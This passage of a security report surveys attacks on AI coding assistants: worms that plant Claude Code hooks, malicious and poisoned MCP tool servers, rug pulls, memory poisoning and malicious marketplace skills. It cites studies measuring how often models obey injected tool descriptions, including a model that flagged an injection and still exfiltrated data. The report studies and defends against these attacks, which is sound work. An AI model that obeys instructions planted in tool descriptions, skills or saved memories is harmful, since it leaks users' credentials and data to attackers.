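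CrowdStrike had trouble detecting the malware reliably. Of the 14 behaviours its engineers investigated, nine produced a usable signal and only two were distinctive enough to use for customer alerts. The malware's actions look normal because coding assistants also write settings, start other programs and contact AI providers. The delay before the second stage runs makes detection even harder, because a company may have deleted the logs of the package's installation by then.

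### Mini Shai-Hulud: session hooks and genuine build records

The original Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025. It stole an npm publishing token, found every package the token could change, added itself to each and published them again. SecurityWeek reports that about 800 packages were infected in total in September and November. A new version, Mini Shai-Hulud, has been active since 29 April 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), and its targets included packages related to the software company SAP. TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, claimed to have written it.

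The best-known victim was TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attackers got in on 11 May without first stealing anyone's password or access token. To save time, TanStack's pipeline reused files between runs by storing them in a cache. A pull request from outside the project triggered a workflow that could write to this cache, and the attackers used it to plant malicious files. Eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started a normal release. The release workflow loaded the malicious files from the cache and ran them.

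The malware then read a short-lived credential from the build server's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish on npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack* (2026) takes these counts from TanStack's own analysis.

These versions carried valid provenance attestations, which CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) calls the first documented case for malicious npm packages. The Nx attackers had used a stolen token from outside the project's pipeline, so their packages had no attestation, which helped the Nx team recognise the attack. Afterwards Nx moved to Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM also adopted. TanStack's attackers worked from inside the pipeline, so the attestations accurately recorded that TanStack's workflow had built the packages. *TanStack and the provenance gap* adds that the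 credential's short life did not stop the malware, which used it before it expired. Socket flagged the packages within six minutes, and TanStack and npm withdrew them later that day.

Mini Shai-Hulud put two files in each repository it could reach: a settings file that ran a command when a Claude Code session started, and a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. OpenSourceMalware reports that the malware wrote the VS Code file to up to fifty branches of a repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, so removing the file from the main branch leaves the others infected.

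The VS Code file copied an earlier campaign called PolinRider, which researchers had found in more than 1,900 public repositories. North Korean hackers had been using similar VS Code tasks since at least December 2025. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked Hackers Target Developers via Malicious VS Code Projects* (2026) describes fake job assessments in which the applicant had to download a project and open it in VS Code. If the applicant agreed to trust the project's author, a background command fetched a backdoor. On macOS, the command could keep running after the editor closed.

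When a programmer opened an affected repository in Claude Code, Mini Shai-Hulud's hook downloaded a program to run JavaScript and used it to search the machine for credentials. Nothing appeared in the terminal, according to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*. Sonar calls this the first attack in the wild designed to persist through AI coding agents, although SANDWORM_MODE had put a tool server in assistants' settings three months earlier. Mini Shai-Hulud's hook was more reliable because it ran regardless of what the model did.

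Mini Shai-Hulud also installed a background program that used a stolen access token and erased the victim's home directory if someone responded to the attack by revoking that token. On 12 May the worm's source code appeared in public GitHub repositories. Akamai could not confirm that it was identical to the code used against TanStack, but it was complete and usable, and anyone could adapt it.

### Miasma, Hades and CHAINDROP: infection through the repository

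Two related worms appeared by June. One of them, Miasma, affected 121 repositories, and SafeDep examined the commit (a saved set of changes) that infected one of these. The commit added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth, the main program. At 4.3 MB, the main program was too large for GitHub's code search to index, so a defender searching for it there would have found nothing. A search for the small settings files could have found the infection.

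Fogel (2026) describes Hades as a later version of Miasma. It could use a single stolen GitHub access token to add settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim was allowed to change. It reached 73 Microsoft repositories. People could become infected just by opening a copy of the repository in one of those programs, without installing a package, and several of the hooks ran without a prompt.

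The CHAINDROP worm followed on 4 August. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), the attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month. The worm spread to more than 400 packages. It ran before an infected package had finished installing, and the packages also contained a Claude Code session hook and a VS Code folder-open task. If the worm stole the right kind of GitHub credential, it committed the hook and the task to up to 50 branches of each repository it could access.

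CHAINDROP could publish further packages only with an npm token that could skip two-factor authentication. Elastic Security Labs therefore recommends avoiding such tokens and upgrading to npm 12, which by default stops packages from running commands before installation. The upgrade blocks CHAINDROP's usual method of infection but has no effect on a hook already in a repository. The worm also looked up its server's address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, so whenever a defender blocked the old address, the attackers could change the record without updating the infected machines.

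CHAINDROP also searched for credentials for AI tools, including Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Its commits appeared under the author name "claude", which might make them look like an assistant's routine work. Defenders can use this name to find the commits, but Fogel, who saw the same forgery in Hades, considers it weak evidence of who wrote the worm.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE: infecting colleagues inside a company

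Unlike the worms, which infected almost anyone they could reach, a suspected North Korean group used the same kind of settings to move through chosen companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the hackers MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and described them in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) gives their other names as UNC1069 and MASAN. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) reports that the victims were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

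Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, describes how the attackers created recruiter profiles with AI-generated photographs on job sites and invited their targets to online meetings. The fake meeting page displayed a technical problem and instructions to fix it by running what looked like a diagnostic script. Running the script gave the attackers their initial access.

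From there they reached the company's internal code repositories and changed the Claude Code settings. When another employee copied an affected repository and started Claude Code in it, the program automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. Employees could therefore be infected through their own company's repository without responding to a recruiter or installing a suspicious package.

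The attackers also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that many companies use. Google, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, says this helped to disguise their lateral movement. An administrator reviewing a list of tokens could easily mistake one with that name for part of an approved product. Each token would also have continued to give the attackers access after someone corrected the settings file.

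The attack on Claude Code used what Google's report calls "native AI agent execution hooks", which the assistant's program runs automatically, so it did not need a software flaw or to deceive the model. AI contributed to the recruiters' photographs, and the assistant gave the attackers a trusted program that would start the download. Cornelißen notes that Google did not specify the type of hook or publish technical signs for recognising SOMBERMEME. Companies therefore have no known file or address to search for and have to look for any unexplained command in their coding assistants' settings.

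### Removing the malware in the right order

Replacing stolen credentials immediately, the usual advice after a theft, could erase the victim's home directory if Mini Shai-Hulud's background program is still running on the machine. heise online relays such advice from Socket for the TanStack attack, which is to replace npm tokens first and GitHub credentials second. Truth in IT instead recommends disabling the program first, then removing the hooks and tasks, and replacing the credentials last. The attacker can still use the stolen credentials until they are replaced, so the whole sequence should take minutes if possible.

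The danger varies between versions. Backslash Security found that the function that repeatedly checks stolen credentials on macOS and Linux was dormant in the August malware. But the worm's code is public, so defenders can't assume the function will be dormant in the next copy, and checking for the background program first takes little effort.

A hook left in place can also expose replacement credentials. The security firm Mitiga demonstrated an attack in which a malicious npm package redirected Claude Code's connections to MCP servers through the attacker's machine. When the user replaced a stolen access token, the new one passed through the same machine. If the user corrected the server's address, a hook changed it back the next time Claude Code loaded. Mitiga's attack was only a demonstration, but any hook that can edit settings could do the same.

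Marlow would have to search the project and personal settings of every assistant in use. For SANDWORM_MODE, Socket also advises checking the template that Git uses for new repositories and looking for MCP servers that nobody remembers adding. Victims of the Nx attack had to delete stored copies of the packages and check the file that runs when a terminal opens, because the malware could add a command there that shut the computer down. If one of the worms infected Marlow, the company would also need to check any packages it publishes, because they could infect its customers.

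### What trust prompts can and cannot stop

Assistant makers have responded mainly by asking users for permission before a project's settings take effect. Check Point Research found that older versions of Claude Code could run a project's hooks without the user's consent, and Anthropic fixed this in September 2025. The website theorydelta calls the fixes for two other Claude Code flaws narrower than they appear, because they added warnings but no sandboxing or signature requirement. A project's hooks can still run once the user dismisses the warning. The site also found that a project's settings could weaken the network restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox for everyone working on it, without asking each person.

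Coding programs still differ in whether they prompt the user before running a task from a project folder. In April and May 2026, a likely North Korean group sent more than 250 emails with links to fake coding assignments to programmers at almost 100 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (2026) reports that VS Code showed a trust prompt when the victim opened the assignment's folder, while Cursor ran the malicious task without one.

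A prompt also helps only with the actions it covers, as Datadog's tests of Codex showed. Microsoft (2026) found a group of malicious repositories with three ways to start the same backdoor, each triggered by a different everyday action. One of the three was a VS Code task. Malware already on the machine may also be able to tamper with the user's answer to the prompt. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft*, Claude Code's personal configuration file holds records of what the user has trusted, alongside tool servers and access tokens. A program that can rewrite this file might therefore be able to give consent on the user's behalf.

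Trust prompts are weakest against an attack like MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's. The user has to decide whether to trust a folder, and employees have good reason to trust their own company's code. SafeDep says that most of these prompts appear only once, so an employee may have approved the folder months before an attacker changed the settings.

Cornelißen recommends treating changes to a coding assistant's settings like changes to the program and assigning required reviewers. At Marlow, a reviewer could then ask why the invoicing project now needed to download something at the start of every session. The repository would have to enforce the review on every branch, since an intruder with a programmer's credentials could otherwise add the hook without review.

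## Malicious tool servers: postmark-mcp and poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker doesn't have to alter a company's settings if someone at the company installs the attacker's tool server. Programmers choose MCP servers much as they choose packages, by name and apparent reputation. Their AI assistants may then use a server many times a day without anyone checking it again.

### postmark-mcp: a mail tool that copied every message

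Companies use the email service Postmark to send messages from their own software. Postmark maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets an agent send mail through the service. In September 2025 an independent developer copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp, the same name as Postmark's repository. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address.

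Looking up the developer of postmark-mcp would have reassured most people. He used his real name, had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, maintained 31 other packages. To suspect the package, a customer would have had to notice that Postmark had not published it. Postmark later said it had no connection with the package, according to Paubox.

Suppose Marlow's assistant uses postmark-mcp to send a customer an invoice. The model writes a tool call containing the recipient, the subject and the text. The assistant program passes the call to the server, which builds the message, adds the attacker's address and hands it to Postmark. Postmark sends the message to both the customer and the attacker. The server then reports success to the model.

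The attacker's address appears in neither the call nor the report, so the model has no evidence that anything is wrong. A more capable or cautious model would have received the same text and reached the same conclusion. The customer can't see a blind copy either. Marlow could find the address only in the server's code or in records of outgoing mail, which is where Koi told victims to look.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but called this a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Elsewhere in the same report, Koi treated all 1,500 downloads as compromised installations, five times the number it had assumed were in active use.

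The dates also make the attack look smaller than Koi suggests when it describes a tool that can earn trust for months before turning malicious. The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and that it was downloaded 1,643 times in total, so Koi's weekly figure covers nearly all of its downloads. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for only two days. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

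When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail until their owners removed them. Koi advised users to uninstall version 1.0.16 or later and replace any credentials they had sent by email. A stolen password-reset message, for example, might let the attacker into an account unrelated to Postmark.

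A tool server can do harm in three ways. Its code can do something besides the task, as in postmark-mcp. Its descriptions or outputs can steer the agent into misusing other tools. Its code or text can also change after a company has approved it.

### When the server's code does something extra

An MCP server that runs on an employee's computer is an ordinary program with that employee's permissions. When the model calls it to do a task, it does the task and anything else its author programmed it to do. As with a malicious hook, the choice of model makes no difference.

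A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line, but many companies don't pin their servers. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) covers an analysis in which Noma Security warns that a server set to "latest" fetches new code each time the agent loads.

Pinning the server may not be enough either. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server in security company Corelight's lab that was configured to use one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The program that launched the server did not use the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. It selected dependency versions from PyPI again each time it rebuilt the server's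 environment.

None of this was an attack, but a hijacked dependency could have arrived the same way. The assistant started that server 162 times in one week, so even a malicious release that was available only briefly would have a fair chance of being picked up. The MCP servers on the workstation also had a lot of access, making more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

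James Lagermann, who discovered the problem, reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that 23 of them, if installed as recommended, would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at each launch or at each installation or rebuild. Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file and starting that copy directly. The assistants started them 457 times in the next two weeks, and none of the dependencies changed. However, somebody has to keep the frozen copies up to date. In one server, 40 packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

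### When the server's text steers the agent

A poisoned description can cause harm even if nobody uses the tool it describes. Suppose Marlow adds a currency converter from an unknown publisher alongside its ticket, database and mail servers. When Ines starts a session, the model receives the descriptions from all four servers together, and the converter's description includes an instruction about how to use the mail tool.

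Later, Ines asks the assistant to email a customer. The model mistakes the converter's instruction for a workplace rule and changes the recipient, or attaches a file that Ines never mentioned. It does this through Marlow's own mail server, which has permission to send mail. The converter has not run, so a log of its use would be empty. *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that servers can influence a model "without ever being invoked".

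A person who approves each action might notice the wrong recipient, but the call would pass an automatic format check because it is a valid request to an approved tool.

Even if a server's operator is honest, a tool's output can also contain an attacker's instructions, as a customer's ticket could at Marlow. Noma describes a case called ContextCrush, in which a programmer using Cursor asks for coding help and the assistant fetches documentation from a library that an attacker has poisoned. Hidden instructions in the documentation direct the assistant to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls, while the programmer sees what looks like ordinary help.

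### When the server changes after approval

A company usually reviews a server only once, when first connecting to it. Researchers call a malicious change made after that review a rug pull. Invariant Labs, a security firm, demonstrated one in April 2025 with a server that at first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved the tool, the server changed its description, and the new text led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

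Totten points out that the risk depends on where the server runs. A company can pin a local server to a specific version and compare each new version with the old one, but the operator of a remote server can change its code at any time, and nothing alerts the customer.

The address of a remote server can also change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Ox Security, a software security firm, collected 5,095 server hostnames from three public registries of MCP servers. More than 2% no longer led anywhere, and some were available to buy. An attacker who bought one could answer requests from every assistant still configured to use it, without any change to the settings the companies had approved.

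*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that attackers tried to spread in August 2026, built to pass a short inspection. It offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, the descriptions and prompts it returned contained instructions to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who listed the tools and tried each one once would have seen only harmless text.

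On 10 August a single GitHub account tried to spread the server by submitting 23 pull requests in 74 minutes to unrelated AI and programming projects. Seventeen added the remote server to a configuration file, four added a command to run a hidden local script, and two proposed listing the server in directories. By the time Fogel's firm, Pillar Security, examined the pull requests, the projects had closed 19 and merged none. The researchers sent the server harmless requests and confirmed that the tool descriptions changed. They did not report any agent obeying the new instructions or any company losing data.

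Pinning would not have helped against this server even if Marlow had run it locally, because its code contained the malicious text from the beginning and never changed. Comparing the tool descriptions over time would have worked. Fogel recommends that assistant programs record a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval, show the user any later difference and ask for approval again before the changed tool can influence a sensitive action. Assistant programs should also set limits that a tool's description can't alter on reading secret files, running code and sending mail.

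Some users choose to always allow a type of request after seeing only a harmless example. Ox Security tested this using Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, and a malicious server. The server first asked for a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. It then asked for a file of secrets and received it without the user being prompted again. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of the setting and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. Only a refusal by the model would have stopped the second request, though a newer model might well have refused it.

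### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning based on real servers. It used 1,348 test cases built on 45 MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case paired a harmless user request with an extra tool whose description contained malicious instructions. The researchers gave the model this tool along with the server's real ones and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what values.

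The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings, with some models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 5.1% for one of the Qwen3 models with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one value in a call the user had asked for succeeded most often, at 46.7%, because the model was already going to make the call and was less likely to detect the change.

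Reasoning made models more vulnerable. The smallest Qwen3 model obeyed the malicious instructions in 14% of cases with reasoning off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models were often easier to attack because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. When attacks failed, the model had most often ignored the malicious text. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

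Those models are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 and checked whether the agents carried out the malicious actions, which MCPTox had not done. Each agent had a trusted server for handling files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned text, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate test server was set up to receive stolen data. The researchers ran 45 attacks against every model, using 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's interface without a framework.

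The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a result, or 22.9%. The secret reached the test server in 255 of those successes. In another 1,067, the agent called one of the attacker's tools, which the researchers had built to record the call without sending anything on, so the figure of 255 understates the danger.

The choice of model affected the results far more than anything else. Claude Fable 5 obeyed the poisoned description in 0.4% of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 times in 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as prompt injection and still made the malicious call.

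The two averages don't show that the problem shrank by a third in a year, because the studies used different attacks and counted success differently. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but in only 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so the choice of attacks and the set-up can change the result enormously. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In the 2026 tests, the newer Claude models all stayed below 2%, against 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate for Mistral's models rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, so a company can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will make it safer.

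Low rates also apply only to the attacks that the researchers tried. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of the tests. If an attack fails against a particular model, the attacker would therefore do better to try different wording than to repeat it. Most of the 45 attacks came from published research, and developers may have trained their models to resist some of them.

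*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also found that better models resist only some attacks. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models on WebMCP, a related protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description had mixed results, and the newer models resisted several of them better. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself succeeded almost every time against both generations.

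### What the software around the model checks

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of all 11 frameworks and found that each one passed tool descriptions to the model without examining them. None limited the length of descriptions or compared them with the server's previous versions, so a server like the one in the August campaign could change its descriptions unnoticed.

Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a trusted tool. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The highest rate, 34.4%, was for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code.

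The researchers reported the problem to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. Shaikh and Montaruli see this as a gap in responsibility. Under the security policy of one framework, Haystack, the application has to check outside input. But a company like Marlow that buys a finished assistant may not know which framework is inside it.

Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious phrases offers some protection. A scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built from published recommendations caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Alfred and Bob (2026) report in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* that a scanner at their small firm, Workloft, caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. However, they chose the planted examples themselves, and they warn that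 the scanner could miss an attack written in plain language, without a web address or an obvious reference to secrets.

### Servers that were malicious from the start

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained instructions aimed at the agent, through prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs when someone installs or loads the server.

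These are percentages of the flagged servers, not of the 542,207 components or of all MCP servers, so they do not show how likely a programmer is to come across a malicious server. At least 62% of the flagged servers had neither feature, so Ox must have flagged them for other reasons. The comparison also leaves out harmful code that runs only when the agent uses a tool. postmark-mcp had this kind of code and would have counted towards neither figure.

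Ox could identify the owner of the source code for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It found that 67% of servers ran on machines controlled by their publisher, where customers cannot check what code is running. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify whether the 70% and 67% figures cover all the servers or only those flagged as suspicious, which may not be typical of the rest.

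The study's most important figure for defenders is that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw. The article doesn't state what this is a percentage of either. It is probably the servers Ox had flagged, since it is hardly plausible that four out of five MCP servers are malicious. A few of the flagged servers may have had an earlier, harmless version that Ox missed.

Defences that detect changes would not have caught those servers. Pinning would have kept the malicious version in place, and a fingerprint taken at approval would have recorded the poisoned description as the correct one. Alfred and Bob acknowledge this weakness in Workloft's scanner, which trusts each tool as first approved. By Ox's figures, checking for later changes could help with at most 18% of the malicious servers. For the rest, the company has to find the problem before connecting to the server, or limit what the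 agent can do afterwards.

Checks for later changes are still worthwhile. Ox counted servers, not victims, and a server that turns malicious after attracting thousands of users could do more harm than dozens that nobody installs. Marlow would need both kinds of check. Before connecting to a server, somebody should read its descriptions in full, confirm who publishes it and find out where it runs. If it runs on the publisher's machines, Marlow cannot inspect the code, so it is safest to give the server only data that Marlow could tolerate losing.

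### Instructions that stay in the agent's memory

Disconnecting a malicious server removes its tool descriptions from future sessions, but anything the agent saved to its memory while the server was connected remains.

Suppose a tool that Marlow uses returns a customer record with an extra sentence written to look like a standing company rule. The model calls its memory tool, which saves the sentence as a note. A week later, Marlow removes the server, but when Ines next starts the assistant, the program automatically loads the saved notes, including that sentence. It now appears among notes about Ines's own preferences instead of as output from an outside tool, so the model is more likely to follow it.

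The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *MCP Security*, by kayssel, summarises his May 2026 account. Rehberger's attack, which he calls SpAIware, misused Copilot's memory tool to plant a lasting entry and combined this with a way of sending data out automatically. Every future session then leaked data to the attacker, who needed no malicious program on the victim's computer.

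It is unclear whether SpAIware still works. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-24299, but that alone doesn't show that every user is protected. A fix might also block new malicious memories without deleting the ones an attacker had already planted, so an organisation that used Copilot before any fix would still have reason to check its users' saved memories.

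Rehberger showed that the attack was possible in one product, and Shaikh and Montaruli's tests give some idea of how often similar attacks succeed more widely. Their memory-poisoning attacks worked in 118 of 1,025 tests (11.5%), about half the rate for all attacks combined. Related attacks, in which malicious text from one phase of the work was meant to take effect in a later one, worked in 38 of 209 tests (18.2%). The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the malicious action during the test, so these rates do not measure how long a planted note would survive in ordinary use.

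Malicious skills can leave instructions behind in the same way. According to Oathe, which audits skills, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found some that add text to a file of the agent's standing instructions, and the text remains after the user uninstalls the skill.

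## Malicious skills and plugins in public marketplaces

Malicious skills usually reach their victims through public marketplaces, which work much like package registries. Attackers have heavily used OpenClaw's marketplace ClawHub and the cloud company Vercel's skills.sh.

Snyk found that people published fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January 2026 and more than 500 a day by early February. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that skills.sh alone lists over a million. The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 public skills for its report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during that period.

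### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder containing one main document and often scripts and reference files. The document opens with a header that gives the skill's name and describes its purpose. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads a skill in stages. The agent reads the header when a session starts, reads the main instructions when a user's request matches the description, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them.

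A skill's description determines when the agent uses it. If Ines installs a skill whose description covers anything to do with invoices, the agent will load it for much of her work at Marlow. An attacker can also use a trusted company's name. In an older collection of 157 malicious skills, 86 came from a single upload that impersonated brands such as Spotify and DocuSign.

A skill's instructions can contain prompt injection, which is harder to guard against here than elsewhere. Developers can train a model to treat a customer's ticket as information only, but a skill is useless unless the agent follows its instructions. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time against Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% against Qwen Code, another coding assistant. Shaikh and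 Montaruli measured a much lower rate, 22.9%, for poisoned tool servers, although the two experiments used different agents and attacks.

The scripts are ordinary programs that run under the user's account. Guo and colleagues found a skill posing as a calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Its code matched that of a malicious PyPI package except for the attacker's address.

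An attacker can also split an attack between the instructions and a script. For example, the agent follows the instructions to prepare a settings file, and the script then reads that file and carries out the attack. Someone who checks only the instructions or only the script may find nothing wrong.

### Why code scanners miss harmful prose

A code scanner looks for signs of harmful programs, such as a connection to a known criminal server or a function that reads saved passwords. In a skill, the harmful action may appear only as a written instruction to the agent. The agent writes the command later, on the victim's machine, so the package never contains the code the scanner looks for.

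Searching for suspicious sentences can also flag legitimate skills, because they contain similar ones. A skill for deploying software has to use cloud credentials, and many setup guides include a step to download and run a program. The scanner would have to check whether such an instruction fits the skill's purpose, since a weather skill, for example, has no reason to read login keys.

Some newer scanners use a language model to read the skill. Tencent's security researchers take this approach in *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) because they think fixed rules cannot express the judgement required. However, an attacker may include instructions aimed at the scanner in the skill's text. The Tencent system treats everything it audits as untrusted to reduce that risk.

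### ClawHub: fake prerequisites

At the start of February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. By 16 February, the marketplace had over 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. The malicious share fell from 12% to under 8% because the total number of skills grew faster than the number of malicious ones.

Other firms published different numbers. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills (under 2%). The Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills uploaded in a coordinated campaign.

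Much of the disagreement comes from what each firm counted. Koi counted skills it judged malicious in the whole marketplace on a given date, and Snyk counted payloads it had confirmed in a smaller set. Antiy counted uploads, so its total may include skills that ClawHub had already removed. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Antiy's total as roughly 20% of ClawHub's listings, but it would be only 11% of the marketplace as Koi found it on 16 February. None of these figures shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

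One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the first 341 malicious skills. Its skills looked professional and offered things people wanted. They included 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that posed as YouTube utilities, and 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's own software. Each had a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program as necessary for the skill to work.

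On Windows, the other program came in a password-protected archive. The archive contained malware that recorded keystrokes, and the password kept automatic scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent this malware for $500 to $1,000 a month, and it steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

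Koi describes a user following these steps by hand, while Guo and colleagues describe an agent carrying them out. The same text works on both people and agents, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Where a person pasted the command, the skill did little more than trick them into installing malware. An agent with permission to run commands could have installed the malware without its user reading the section.

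The other six skills used different methods. Two contained a working search tool for a betting site, with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of genuine code. The backdoor opened when someone used the search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation would have missed it. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which can hold keys, to an outside address.

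Some of the early skills also gave attackers lasting access. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, skills posing as automatic updaters created a scheduled job that kept the victim's machine in contact with the attacker's server after the user had removed the skill.

### What ClawHub's scanners let through

ClawHub removed these campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious, but attackers could easily publish new copies. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that ClawHub took down on 3 February. A variant with a slightly different name soon appeared and had nearly 100 installs.

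ClawHub then began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills available for download. Two used the fake prerequisite that Koi had documented in more than 300 skills, but with a new server. In another, the attacker put the malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 MB of meaningless characters after it. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and this skill got past both VirusTotal and ClawScan.

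The remaining two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One gave financial advice and made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question about money. The agent then recommended them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new coin, which the operator had already bought at the lowest price.

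Scanning for malicious code could not have caught either scheme, because the harm was in what the agent recommended or bought. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

### skills.sh: copies that turned malicious

The attacker on skills.sh started with safe skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account that first became active on 2 July 2026. The account's owner registered a look-alike web address for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name.

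The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. They were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the copies in seven places. It contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and to avoid the genuine Paperclip package. The same day, the skills reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.

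An inspection of the skills in the first six days would have found nothing malicious, but most of the installs probably came later. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills. By 2 August, the whole family had passed 1.7 million, so the skills kept gaining installs for three weeks after they became malicious.

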